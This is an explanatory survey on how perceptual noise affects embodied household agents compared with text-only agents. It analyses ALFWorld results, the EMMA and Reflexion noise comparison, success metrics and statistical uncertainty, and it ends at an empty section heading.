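# Visual noise and the reliability of embodied agents compared with text-only agents

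## What noise is for an agent that acts, and how its effect is measured

An embodied agent perceives and acts in a physical or simulated three-dimensional space, so each action changes what it perceives next. Household robots are the usual example, though researchers do much of their testing in simulated apartments. A text-only agent, usually a language model, can attempt the same tasks, but it receives the state of the world as words, not images. Comparing the two can show how much of an embodied agent's failure comes from seeing and how much from planning. The comparison depends on perceptual noise, which is any difference between the true state of the scene and what the agent perceives.

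### One task in two forms

A text-only agent told to "put a clean apple in the fridge" also reads a description of its surroundings, such as "You arrive at countertop 1. On the countertop 1, you see an apple 1, and a mug 1." It responds with a command to take the apple, reads that it now holds the apple, and goes on to the sink and the fridge in the same way. The wording follows the templates of *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a simulator that offers the same household tasks in text and in images.

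An embodied agent gets the same instruction and a camera image. In the image, the apple is a patch of red or green pixels, perhaps half hidden by a kettle, and nothing labels it as an apple or marks the fridge door as open or closed. The agent has to work this out, and often it must also turn "go to the fridge" into a series of small movements and turns. A difference in scores between the two versions may therefore not be due to vision, because an agent that sees perfectly can still bump into a table.

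Either way, the agent runs in a loop. *EMBODIEDEVAL* (Cheng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives this loop as an algorithm for models that take images. The simulator loads a scene and returns a first observation. At each step, the model receives the task, the permitted actions and the history, and picks one action. The simulator carries it out, updates the world and returns a new observation. Predicates (true-or-false tests on the state of the world) then determine whether the task is complete. If the agent reaches the step limit first, the episode counts as a failure.

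The predicates check the simulator's true state rather than the camera image, so blurring the image can affect the score only by changing what the agent does. Each action determines what the agent sees next. One misread label early on can send it into the wrong room, where it collects images it would not otherwise have seen. A recogniser's accuracy on a fixed set of photographs is therefore a poor predictor of how often an agent using it will finish a task.

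### Four places where noise can enter

Research on self-driving cars has a compact notation for this. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, split a car into sensing $S$, perception $P$ and a driving policy $DP$. Sensing turns the world $W$ into raw data, perception turns the data into a list of objects $\tilde{W}$, and the policy picks a response from that list:

$$\tilde{W} = P(S(W)) = W + E, \qquad \text{response} = DP(\tilde{W})$$

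$E$ is the perception error. In a household agent, a planner replaces the driving policy, and this planner is often a language model that reads the list as text. Noise can then enter in the scene, at the sensor, in the perception output, or in the text that reaches the planner.

Noise in the scene includes a lamp that is off, glare on the fridge door, and a kettle in front of the apple. The agent can act to reduce such noise, for example by stepping sideways to look behind the kettle. An experiment that changes the scene therefore tests the whole system, including movement. It also makes the causes of failure harder to separate, since a kettle that hides the apple may also block the arm. For this reason, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a robustness benchmark for robot manipulation, sorts its tests by where the change is made. An environment perturbation changes the simulated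 scene, which may also change the images, while a vision perturbation changes only the images.

To study sensor noise, researchers usually apply a corruption, a controlled degradation of the input at a stated severity. Blur and random pixel noise are typical for colour cameras. A depth camera, which measures the distance to each point, can return missing or wrong values on glass and mirrors. *ROBUSTNAV* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) grades most of its visual corruptions from level 1 to level 5. This kind of test leaves the room and motors unchanged, so a change in success can be attributed to the image. It does not show that synthetic blur resembles what a real camera produces, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues accept that some approximation error will always remain.

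The name of a corruption can also be misleading about where it enters. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026), a navigation benchmark, imitates uneven room lighting by laying a darkening mask over the image, and an obstruction on the lens by drawing a black disc in the middle of the frame. The disc is a fair imitation of a smudge, which would move with the camera. The mask also moves with the camera, so it imitates a dark corner less well, because a robot can move out of a real one.

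Piazzoni and colleagues list several kinds of error in the output of perception: missed and invented objects, wrong labels, wrong sizes and positions, and errors that change over time, as when a tracker loses an object it had found. A household agent can also misread an object's state and take an open fridge for a closed one. To study such errors, a researcher can take oracle perception, a correct list of objects and states from the simulator, and deliberately add errors to it. *PRISM* (Lim, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a household benchmark, makes this possible with a replaceable perception module.

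When researchers insert errors directly into the planner's input, they know exactly which error it received. This method bypasses the camera and the recogniser, so it cannot show how often such errors arise or which objects they affect. Piazzoni and colleagues consider an error model valid only if the agent behaves with it as it would with the real perception system. Deleting objects at random is unlikely to meet that condition, because distance, size and occlusion all influence which objects a real system misses.

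Finally, the planner can receive a false sentence even when the object list is right. The reference agent of Lim and colleagues has a memory module that condenses observations and past actions into a written summary, which may still list the apple as on the counter after someone has moved it. The instruction may also be garbled. Editing this text tests how a planner reasons from false premises, but doesn't test vision. Errors in text are the only kind of noise that can reach a text-only agent, so they are the natural way to give both kinds of agent the same error.

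Not every agent has all these places where noise can be added. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text, and it can plan directly from an image without first listing the objects in it. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. A researcher can blur the images or reword the instruction for either model, but there may be no object list to edit. Findings from edited lists therefore apply to such models only by analogy.

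### How small error rates compound

Many perception errors are harmless. Overlooking the mug costs nothing if the task concerns the apple. Suppose, though, that a task has $n$ steps, that each step needs one correct perception, and that the agent gets each one right with probability $p$. If a single error ruins the run, then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^{n}$$

For 20-step tasks, an agent finishes about 82% at $p = 0.99$ and about 36% at $p = 0.95$, so a four-point difference in perception becomes a 46-point difference in finished tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same formula as a baseline for language-model agents and notes that at $p = 0.99$ the chance of an error-free run drops below one half at 69 steps. At $p = 0.95$, this happens at 14 steps.

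The formula assumes that an error at one step makes an error at the next neither more nor less likely. Random errors, which differ from one look to the next, can come close to meeting this assumption, but systematic errors, which recur whenever the agent faces the same scene, violate it. Suppose a recogniser is right in 95% of looks on average, but all its mistakes come from one kitchen in twenty, where it labels a green apple a pear every time. The agent then succeeds in 95% of kitchens, far more than the 36% that the formula predicts. In the remaining 5% it fails on every attempt, and looking again does not help.

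Smaller differences between scenes have the same effect to a lesser degree. If $p$ is 0.99 in half the kitchens and 0.91 in the other half, its average is still 0.95, but the average success rate over 20 steps is about 48%.

This makes curves of success against task length hard to interpret. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord modelled agents with a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that hasn't yet failed has the same risk of failing in each further unit of task length. Success then declines exponentially, as $p^n$ does. Ord later concluded that the hazard probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a single curve drawn over many tasks cannot show this. Agents tend to fail early on hard tasks, so the runs that last longer are mostly on easy ones, and the pooled failure rate falls even if the rate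 is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish this effect from a hazard that falls within the task.

The formula $p^n$ also leaves out recovery. An agent that misses the apple from the doorway may spot it from two steps closer. This raises the success rate above $p^n$, by an amount that depends on whether the second look is independent of the first. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run as clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. In that model, long-run survival depends mainly on how readily the agent detects a contaminated state and recovers from it.

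Errors can also cause further errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the term "self-conditioning" for when a language model makes mistakes because its history contains its earlier ones. An embodied agent's wrong note about where the apple is could have the same effect. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which seems right here too. Independent compounding explains why a recogniser that looks nearly perfect may not be good enough, but it does not predict any particular agent's score.

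### Scores for success and for robustness

The basic measure is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent meets every goal condition within the step limit. It gives no partial credit, so an agent told to put a clean apple in the fridge scores zero if it puts a dirty one there, the same as if it had done nothing. Some benchmarks therefore also report goal-condition success, the share of conditions met.

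A navigation agent succeeds if it stops within a set distance of the goal, but that distance varies between benchmarks. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) recommends a default of twice the width of the agent's body. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 metres as the typical threshold for agents that follow spoken or written directions. Success rates from benchmarks with different thresholds are not comparable.

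Anderson and colleagues also require the agent to signal that it is done, and they judge its position at that moment. This matters under noise because an agent can reach the fridge, fail to recognise it and walk on. The oracle success rate, which is unrelated to oracle perception, counts an episode as a success if the agent comes within range of the goal at any time. A large gap between this rate and the ordinary success rate suggests that the agent has trouble stopping at the goal.

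Success alone ignores wandering. Anderson and colleagues proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(d_i,\ell_i)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of episodes, $S_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ succeeds and 0 otherwise, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and $d_i$ is the length of the path the agent took. An agent has an SPL of 0.5 if it succeeds in half the episodes by the shortest path, or if it always succeeds but travels twice as far as it needs to. Noise could produce either pattern, so telling them apart requires the success rate as well as SPL. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) adds that SPL does not penalise turning on the spot, which a confused agent might do, and that it does not allow comparison between datasets whose shortest paths differ much in length.

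Two further numbers express the damage that noise does:

$$\text{absolute drop} = SR_{\text{clean}} - SR_{\text{noisy}}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{SR_{\text{noisy}}}{SR_{\text{clean}}}$$

Absolute drop and retention can rank the same agents in opposite order. An agent whose success rate falls from 90% to 60% loses 30 percentage points and retains 67% of its performance, while one that falls from 30% to 15% loses 15 points and retains 50%. The weaker agent looks more robust by absolute drop but less robust by retention. Absolute drop is useful for estimating how many more tasks will fail because of noise, and retention for estimating how much of a skill survives it.

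Retention can mislead when success rates are low, a weakness Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in their version, the Performance Retention Score. An agent whose success rate falls from 4% to 3% retains 75% of its performance but is useless in both conditions. Chen and colleagues report retention as "relative robustness" alongside both success rates, so readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

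### How much a small trial can show

A success rate is an estimate from a limited number of episodes, and trials on physical robots are often small. Suppose a robot succeeds in 8 trials out of 10. The usual textbook interval, 80% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 55% to 105%, which is impossible at the upper end. The Wilson interval avoids this. With observed rate $\hat{p}$, $n$ trials and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its limits are

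$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 8 successes in 10 trials, this gives an interval of about 49% to 94%, so the robot may succeed about half the time or nearly always. With 80 successes in 100 trials, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%.

If the same robot succeeds in 5 of 10 trials with noise added, its success rate appears to drop by 30 points, but the interval for the noisy condition runs from about 24% to 76% and overlaps widely with the clean one. Pairing episodes makes the comparison more precise. Chen and colleagues match every perturbed episode with a clean one that has the same task and random seed, so differences in task difficulty largely cancel out and the informative episodes are those whose outcome changed. Even with pairing, ten trials are too few. If three episodes went from success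 to failure and none went the other way, the result could easily be chance, because three changed episodes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time even if noise had no effect.

These intervals are also calculated as if the trials were independent draws from the situations of interest, but ten trials in one kitchen sample only that kitchen. If the recogniser has a systematic problem with green apples and the kitchen has only a red one, a hundred more trials there will narrow the interval without revealing the problem.

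## ALFWorld: the same household tasks in text and in images

The apple-and-fridge example takes its wording from ALFWorld, which Shridhar and colleagues released in 2020. It came with an agent called BUTLER, which learned the household tasks in text and then attempted them from images. BUTLER's scores are now of historical interest, but they include results from a run with oracle perception, and later comparisons of text and vision still use the same kinds of task.

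### Two versions of one room

ALFWorld combines ALFRED, a collection of household tasks set in the THOR simulator, which renders rooms as images, with TextWorld, an engine for text games. Shridhar and colleagues used PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, to describe each ALFRED scene as a list of facts such as "the mug is in the microwave" and "the microwave is closed". TextWorld builds a game from this list. When the player opens the microwave, the engine changes "closed" to "open" and reports the change using a sentence template.

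The six types of task are putting an object in a given place; cleaning, heating or cooling an object and then putting it in a given place; putting two objects of one kind in the same place; and examining an object under a lamp. Agents are tested on 140 "seen" tasks, set in rooms from the training set with the objects rearranged, and 134 "unseen" tasks, set in new rooms.

The text game doesn't require the agent to make small movements, and it leaves out some physical limits. For example, the agent can put a large pot into a small microwave, which may be impossible in the simulator.

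### From image to action in BUTLER

BUTLER's detector is a Mask R-CNN network tuned on 50,000 images from ALFRED. At each step, it outlines the objects in the camera image and assigns each to one of 73 classes. BUTLER then inserts the class names into ALFWorld's template sentences and numbers the objects to distinguish those of the same class. After commands that don't involve looking, the sentence only confirms that the command worked, or reads "Nothing happens" if it didn't.

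A text policy reads the goal, the recent sentences and the opening description of the room, and writes the next command. It learned only in TextWorld, by imitating a rule-based expert. If a command fails, the policy tries its next-best alternatives.

Finally, a controller turns the command into movements. For "go to fridge 1", it plans the shortest path on a ready-made map of the room. To pick something up, it passes the detector's outline of the object to the simulator. BUTLER never has to find the fridge by sight, because the map gives its position and the opening description lists every surface and container in the room. Shridhar and colleagues call the map a strong assumption.

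### What BUTLER lost between text and images

Shridhar and colleagues tested BUTLER in text, then from images with no further training, and then with an oracle. In the oracle run, the simulator's own object labels replaced the detector, and the controller teleported the agent to its destination. The success rates on unseen tasks, in per cent, were:

| Task type | Text | Images | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
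| Put in place | 50 | 24 | 31 |
| Examine under lamp | 39 | 0 | 12 |
| Clean | 74 | 22 | 41 |
| Heat | 83 | 16 | 60 |
| Cool | 91 | 19 | 27 |
| Put two in place | 65 | 8 | 29 |
| All types, one agent | 35 | 10 | 26 |

For the agent that learned all six task types, success was 25 points lower in images than in text, and the oracle recovered 16 of those points. The oracle removed both detection and navigation errors, so the 16 points are not all due to vision. The other 9 points remained lost even with correct labels and teleporting. Shridhar and colleagues attribute them partly to physical constraints that the text game lacks, such as the size of objects. They also list misdetections and collisions as causes, although the oracle should have removed both.

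The share of lost points that the oracle recovers depends heavily on the task, with 44 of 67 recovered for heating but only 8 of 72 for cooling. A separate agent produced each result, and Shridhar and colleagues chose the agents in a way that favours the text scores. They trained eight copies per task type and kept the one that did best on the text version of the test. In a separate experiment they chose copies by training score instead, and text success on unseen cleaning tasks was 39% rather than 74%.

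The oracle score is also uncertain. In Shridhar and colleagues' comparison of training methods, which reports peak scores, the text-trained agent reached 34.3% rather than 26% on unseen tasks with oracle perception and control. The 95% Wilson interval for a score of 26% on 134 tasks runs from about 19% to 34%, so the two results are just about compatible. Perception and control account for about two thirds of BUTLER's loss in new rooms if the oracle score is 26%, and for nearly all of it if the score is 34.3%.

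In the same comparison, where both agents had oracle perception during the test, an agent trained only in the simulator did better than the text-trained agent in familiar rooms (33.6% against 27.1%) but worse in new ones (23.1% against 34.3%). Learning from text seemed to help an agent in unfamiliar rooms even when its perception was perfect.

Shridhar and colleagues also tested agents that don't use the template sentences, training each on all six task types for 50,000 episodes. BUTLER, which uses the sentences, completed 18.8% of seen tasks and 10.1% of unseen tasks. An agent given features from ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, completed 10.0% and 6.0%. An agent given features from the same type of detector as BUTLER's completed 11.4% and 4.5%, and an agent with no observations completed 0%.

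The detector result suggests that some of the advantage of words comes from their format. The same kind of network processed the same kind of images, but success in new rooms was less than half as high when the agent received image features instead of sentences. The evidence is thin, because the difference on the unseen tasks is only seven or eight tasks and because an agent that takes image features cannot train in a text game as BUTLER did.

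### Differences that are not visual noise

Later studies found further differences between the two versions, some of which favour text-only agents. Aissi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *VIPER*, point out that the text version reveals object identifiers and objects that are not visible in the image. Hidden objects count as perceptual noise, but identifiers are labels assigned by the simulator, so an agent that correctly sees six cabinets still can't tell which of them is "cabinet 3". It may need that number to issue a command.

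VIPER is built much like BUTLER, except that a VLM describes each image in free text and a large language model chooses the action. It completes 75% of unseen tasks overall, but only 53% of those that involve two objects of the same kind. Aissi and colleagues note that text-based agents have an advantage on these tasks because they receive identifiers and object counts. This can't be the whole explanation, because some text-only agents also struggle with two-object tasks. In the same comparison, AutoGen completes 41% of them against 77% of tasks overall, and DEPS completes 0% against 76%.

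Aissi and colleagues also swapped VIPER's components. Replacing the 220-million-parameter model that describes the images with an 8-billion-parameter one changed success by only 2%. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter language model with a 1-billion-parameter one cut success from 72% to 57%. They conclude that reasoning is more critical than perception. But perception errors could still matter, because both image-describing models may miss the same objects. Feeding the simulator's own descriptions to the same language model would test this more directly.

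Other differences work against text-only agents. *TALES* (2025), a suite of text games that includes ALFWorld, notes that ALFWorld has only one error message, "Nothing happens", so a player can't tell whether a command was badly worded or physically impossible. According to *TALES*, the images made up for this in the original design, but they can do so only in part. In *GTR-Turbo* (2025), a study of VLM agents, an illegal action leaves the image unchanged. *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent* (2026), which tests agents on ALFRED, likewise takes an unchanged image as the sign that an action failed. An unchanged image may show that the fridge door is still shut, but it doesn't show whether the command was badly worded.

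Poor feedback hurt BUTLER's performance even without images. Without its retry procedure, BUTLER tended to repeat a failed command, and its success rate on seen tasks in the text game fell from 40% to 19%. The full agent's success rate on seen tasks also fell from 40% to 19% when it moved from text to images.

The simulator can also make a task impossible. Liu, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023), in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*, built an image-only version of ALFWorld called VizALF. They found that errors in the code for low-level actions made 64 of 187 evaluation tasks impossible in familiar settings, and 52 of 190 in unfamiliar ones. (Elsewhere they give the size of the second set as 192.) An agent with perfect vision would have scored at most 66% and 73%, and anyone comparing those scores with text results without accounting for the errors would have attributed the shortfall to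 the agent's vision.

Liu and colleagues corrected for these faults by dividing every agent's success rate by that of an oracle agent. Their own agent, which feeds encoded images directly into a language model, had corrected scores of 55.3% in familiar settings and 27.8% in unfamiliar ones. If the oracle completed every task that could be completed, the uncorrected rates were about 36% and 20%. VIPER's 75% is above the 73% ceiling, so the faults can't be equally common in every later version of the image tasks.

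In VizALF, Liu and colleagues also trained a language model to write out a whole sequence of actions from the goal alone, without seeing anything. It scored 35.4% in familiar settings and 22.4% in unfamiliar ones. An agent that read automatic captions of the images scored 53.2% and 20.3%. The captions helped a good deal in familiar settings but not in unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the change of setting hurt the agents that depended on observations.

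These blind scores are far above the 0% that Shridhar and colleagues found for an agent without observations. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues removed the object numbers, changing "cabinet 1" to "cabinet", so a blind agent no longer had to guess the right number. Their agent also started from a pretrained language model, which contains some knowledge of where people keep apples. Success in the image version therefore doesn't by itself prove that an agent used the images well.

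### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The best published scores for text and images are closer together than BUTLER's were, but the agents and tests differ too much to show that the gap has narrowed. The best text-only agents now score so close to the maximum on ALFWorld that it has little room left to measure improvement. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) reports 98.7% on the 134 test tasks, about half a task more than the 98.3% for WALL-E 2.0, an earlier agent.

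Image scores are scarcer because, according to *TALES*, work on language models has settled on the text version. Even *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026), which studies agents that can process images, gives them only text in ALFWorld. The highest image score in the studies compared here is 87%, reported by Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025) in *MCTS-EP*, compared with 82% for EMMA, an earlier image-based agent. Other studies may have reported higher scores. Xu and colleagues used tree search, which explores many possible sequences of actions, to find successful runs, then trained their agents on those runs.

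Studies that report both versions give very different pictures of the gap:

| Agent | Text (%) | Images (%) | Retention (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BUTLER, unseen tasks | 35 | 10 | 29 |
| GPT-4o, unseen tasks | 83.6 | 24 | 29 |
| SEEA-R1, unseen tasks | 85.1 | 36.2 | 43 |
| MCTS-EP | 92 | 87 | 95 |

Retention here is the image score divided by the text score, so it also reflects every difference described above. The figures for GPT-4o and SEEA-R1 come from *SEEA-R1*, in which Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined tree search with reinforcement learning. They took GPT-4o's text score from earlier work, so its prompts may not have matched those in the image test. For their own agent, they trained two related models, one for text and one for images, with the same method and found a gap of 49 points between them.

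Xu and colleagues found a gap of only 5 points between their text and image agents, but probably on a small test. Their image agent succeeded on 90% of simple placing tasks and 50% of two-object tasks. A single run on the standard unseen set could not produce either rate, because that set has 24 tasks of the first type and 17 of the second. All the rates they report would fit a set of 60 tasks, split by type into 10, 14, 11, 10, 9 and 6. If this reconstruction from rounded figures is right, the text agent completed 55 tasks and the image agent 52, a difference that could easily be chance. The two agents also used base models from different families, Llama 3.1 for text and Qwen2-VL for images.

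Even so, the difference between 87% and 36% on images is too large to be explained by a small test. The models' ability to interpret images probably doesn't explain it either, because Tian and colleagues built their image agent on Qwen2.5-VL, the successor to the model that Xu and colleagues used, at the same size of 7 billion parameters. Differences in training, in the test tasks or in how the agents choose actions are more plausible causes. Aissi and colleagues offer such an explanation for why RL4VLM, another image-based agent, scored 21% against VIPER's 75%. Unlike VIPER, RL4VLM writes its actions freely instead of choosing among possible ones, and it keeps no record of its past actions.

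Test sets differ even between text-only studies. *ACCORD* (2026) uses 109 unseen tasks, while *EVOKE* (2026) uses the standard 134. *ACCORD* adds a second agent that pieces together the state of the room from past actions and observations, which raised success from 70.6% to 78.0% for GPT-5-mini and from 80.7% to 88.1% for Qwen3.5-27B. *EVOKE* allows 50 actions per task. In Aissi and colleagues' results, image-based agents that never succeed average exactly 30 steps per episode, which suggests a stricter limit.

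The inputs don't match either. ALFWorld supplies a text description with each image. *GTR-Turbo* warns that a VLM may rely heavily on this description, so it gives its agent only the image and past actions. Tian and colleagues describe their image setting in one place as "text+visual", so their agent may have received some text too.

A list of available actions can also reveal part of the scene. *EVOKE* gives its text-only agent such a list at every step. If an image-based agent receives a list that includes "take apple 1 from countertop 2", it learns from words that an apple is on the counter. Shridhar and colleagues tried training BUTLER with such lists, but the agent failed to learn which actions were possible and then completed no tasks in the simulator.

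The image scores from 2025 also come from GPT-4o and from agents built on open models of about 7 billion parameters. These models are weak by 2026 standards, so the scores are a poor guide to how the strongest current models would do with the same images.

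## EMMA and Reflexion: the direct comparison under noise

The ALFWorld scores so far come from agents whose inputs were not deliberately corrupted. In *Embodied Multi-Modal Agent trained by an LLM from a Parallel TextWorld*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) also compared their image-based agent, EMMA, with Reflexion, a text-only agent, while corrupting the inputs to both. EMMA held up better as the noise increased. This would show that images are a more robust input than words only if the two corruptions did comparable damage and the agents were otherwise alike.

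### How EMMA learned from a text-only expert

EMMA is built from InstructBLIP, an existing VLM. An image encoder turns a 224-by-224-pixel picture into numerical features, and a second network condenses them into 32 "visual tokens". A single linear projection layer converts these tokens into the format the language model uses for words. The language model, Vicuna-7B, takes them together with the instruction and generates a command such as "heat egg 1 with microwave 1".

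Yang and colleagues trained only EMMA's projection layer and froze the rest of the model. The way its encoder processes noisy images therefore comes entirely from training before ALFWorld.

The first stage of training was behaviour cloning, in which an agent learns to copy recorded demonstrations. A rule-based planner with full knowledge of the simulator produced 15,247 episodes, or about 179,000 pairs of images and commands. An InstructBLIP agent trained only on these demonstrations completed just 22% of unseen tasks. A known weakness of behaviour cloning is that the recordings cover only situations the planner got into. An agent that opens the wrong cabinet may have no example to copy, and is then likely to make further mistakes.

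DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, addresses this weakness. The agent being trained acts for itself, and an expert provides the action it would have taken in each situation the agent reached. These corrections go into a growing dataset, the agent trains on it, and the cycle repeats. EMMA's expert was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model that cannot process images, so Yang and colleagues took the true state of each scene from the simulator and converted it into the kind of text ALFWorld uses. The expert thus had oracle perception, and EMMA learned to match, from pixels, the actions the expert chose from a correct description. A second copy of the language model reviewed EMMA's past attempts and wrote advice for the expert.

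The training objective is a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one output to another. Let $o$ be the image, $a$ the agent's own action and $a^*$ the expert's. For each step in the dataset, EMMA minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^*\mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^*\mid o)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o)}\right)$$

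Here $\pi_\theta$ gives EMMA's action probabilities, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives those of the reference agent (the agent after behaviour cloning), and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The loss falls when the expert's action becomes more likely than it was for the reference agent, or when EMMA's own action becomes less likely. If the two actions are the same, the terms cancel, so EMMA learns only from steps where its action differs from the expert's. The constant $\beta$, set to 0.1, controls how far EMMA may drift from the reference agent.

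At test time, EMMA acts without the expert. In Yang and colleagues' formulation, it picks each action using only the instruction and the current image.

### Reflexion and the clean scores

Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a prompted language model with no training on the task. It plays the text version of ALFWorld. After an attempt, it writes a short reflection on the feedback and stores it in memory to read during later attempts. Yang and colleagues give their own reviewing model an example of such a reflection, which points out that the agent kept examining a stove burner when it should have been heating a mug.

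Without noise, EMMA completed 82% of the 134 unseen tasks from images (about 110 tasks), and Reflexion completed 91% from text (about 122). The 95% Wilson intervals are about 75% to 88% for EMMA and 85% to 95% for Reflexion, so Reflexion is probably the better agent without noise, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The lead also varies by type of task. Reflexion was 25 points ahead on simple placing tasks and 21 points ahead on tasks with two objects, but the agents tied on cooling and EMMA was 4 points ahead on heating.

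### What happened as noise increased

Yang and colleagues suspected that Reflexion's lead depended on its exact descriptions, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have. To test this, they corrupted the observations of both agents at a series of "noise rates". For EMMA, they cut a random portion out of each image, enlarged or shrank it to a fixed size and used it in place of the original. For Reflexion, they replaced random tokens in the text with arbitrary ones. (A token is the unit in which a language model reads text, usually a word or part of a word.)

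The EMMA paper reports that EMMA stayed "significantly more robust" than Reflexion as the noise rate rose. It shows this result in a graph but prints no success rates under noise, so readers can't calculate from printed numbers how far each agent's success rate fell or what share of it remained. The paper also doesn't describe any statistical test or give the number of episodes behind each point on the graph. If each point comes from 134 tasks, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. The CVPR 2024 version has the label "10x larger" beside the graph but doesn't explain it, so the label should not be taken to mean that EMMA is ten times as robust.

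The meaning of the noise rate is also unclear. For text, a rate of 20% presumably means one token in five. For images, it could mean that the crop removes 20% of the picture or that a crop replaces one picture in five. Yang and colleagues also give no rule for choosing the crop size.

Ao, Salim and Khan (2025), in *EMAC+*, repeated the test with a new agent. EMAC+ uses the same frozen InstructBLIP components as EMMA and also trains a projection layer, but it adds a language model that revises the plan in response to what happens. It completed 88% of the 134 tasks on clean images, about eight tasks more than EMMA. Under the same two corruptions, it was more stable than both Reflexion and EMMA. Ao and colleagues attribute its advantage over EMMA to the replanning. They too show the noise results only as a graph.

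This repetition probably adds little, because Ao and colleagues seem to have copied the clean scores from Yang and colleagues' table. The scores for EMMA and Reflexion match down to the average number of steps. Both tables also list BUTLER's 26% as a score from the text environment, although it came from the simulator run with oracle perception. Ao and colleagues don't say whether they ran EMMA and Reflexion again for the noise test.

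EMAC+'s advantage over EMMA may also be partly due to uncorrupted text. In the method Ao and colleagues describe, the replanning model receives a text version of the scene as well as feedback from the image-based agent. They describe corrupting the images, but not this text. If the replanning model was active during the test and its text was clean, EMAC+ had a second, accurate source of information about the scene that EMMA lacked. It is also unclear which model did the replanning. Ao and colleagues name text-davinci-003 as the expert but say that they fine-tuned the language model with LoRA. LoRA modifies a model's weights, and OpenAI never released those of text-davinci-003.

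### Does the image encoder filter out noise?

Yang and colleagues write that EMMA's robustness "could be attributed" to its image encoder, which they describe as good at filtering out visual noise. A language model, by contrast, takes in corrupted tokens directly. Ao and colleagues give the same explanation with less hedging.

Yang and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system, on the reviewing model, the behaviour cloning and the preference loss. Ao and colleagues did the same for replanning and the preference loss. None of these ablations changed the encoder, and neither group says it ran any of them under noise.

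A simple way to test whether the encoder filters out the corruption would be to measure how much the 32 visual tokens change when the image is cropped. If it does, the tokens should stay nearly the same. A second test would be to corrupt the visual tokens after the encoder produces them. EMMA's language model would then receive damaged input directly, as Reflexion's does, and should become fragile if the explanation is right. A third would be to give the same noisy images to the InstructBLIP agent that scored 22%. It has the same frozen encoder as EMMA, so it should retain a similar share of its success, although that share would be hard to measure with such a low score.

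Even if the encoder copes well with crops, it may not cope as well with other kinds of noise. Developers routinely crop and resize training images at random so that image encoders learn to recognise objects at different sizes and positions. Crops are therefore common in the training data of such an encoder, while arbitrary tokens in the middle of a sentence are much less common in a language model's. A test with blur, darkness or random pixel noise in the images, or with ordinary spelling mistakes in the text, could give a different result.

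### Equal noise rates do not mean equal damage

Suppose Reflexion needs to read that "apple 1" is on the counter. If "apple" and "1" are one token each and the noise rate is 20%, both survive with probability $0.8^2 = 0.64$. In the other 36% of cases, the agent loses the object's name or the number it needs for its next command.

Suppose a noise rate of $r$ means a crop that keeps a share $1-r$ of the image's area and is equally likely to fall anywhere within the frame. At 20%, the crop's sides are $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$ times as long as the original's. A small object at a random position stays in view 80% of the time. An object in the centre always stays in view, and resizing makes it about 12% wider and taller, so the crop may make the apple easier to recognise.

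| Noise rate | Both tokens of "apple 1" survive | Object at a random position stays in view | Object in the centre stays in view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 81% | 90% | 100% |
| 20% | 64% | 80% | 100% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 100% |

A crop can remove an object at the centre of an image only if it cuts away more than 75% of the area. Agents in ALFWorld usually face the surface they have just walked to, so the relevant objects are probably closer to the centre than they would be by chance. This calculation assumes a particular meaning for the noise rate, but it shows how the same rate can damage an image mildly and a sentence severely.

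The comparison also favours text in some ways. Many tokens are dispensable, and a capable language model can still understand "On the countertop 1, you banana an apple 1". An arbitrary token is also usually out of place, so the agent may notice the error. It would have no such clue if the text said "pear 1" instead of "apple 1", which is the kind of error a real recogniser makes. Cropping an image can also mislead an agent by removing context. An enlarged patch of white, for example, could be a fridge or a cupboard.

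Redundancy may matter more than the difference between pixels and words. An apple covers many pixels, and any large part of it is enough to identify it, while ALFWorld's templates usually mention the apple once per observation. Text can be made redundant too. Suppose the simulator printed each observation three times, with independent noise in each copy, and the agent accepted any token on which at least two copies agreed. At a noise rate of 20%, a token would survive with probability $0.8^3 + 3(0.8^2)(0.2) = 0.896$ (ignoring the tiny chance that two copies contain the same wrong token). Both tokens of "apple 1" would then survive 80% of the time instead of 64%, even though the input is still text.

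### Other differences between the agents

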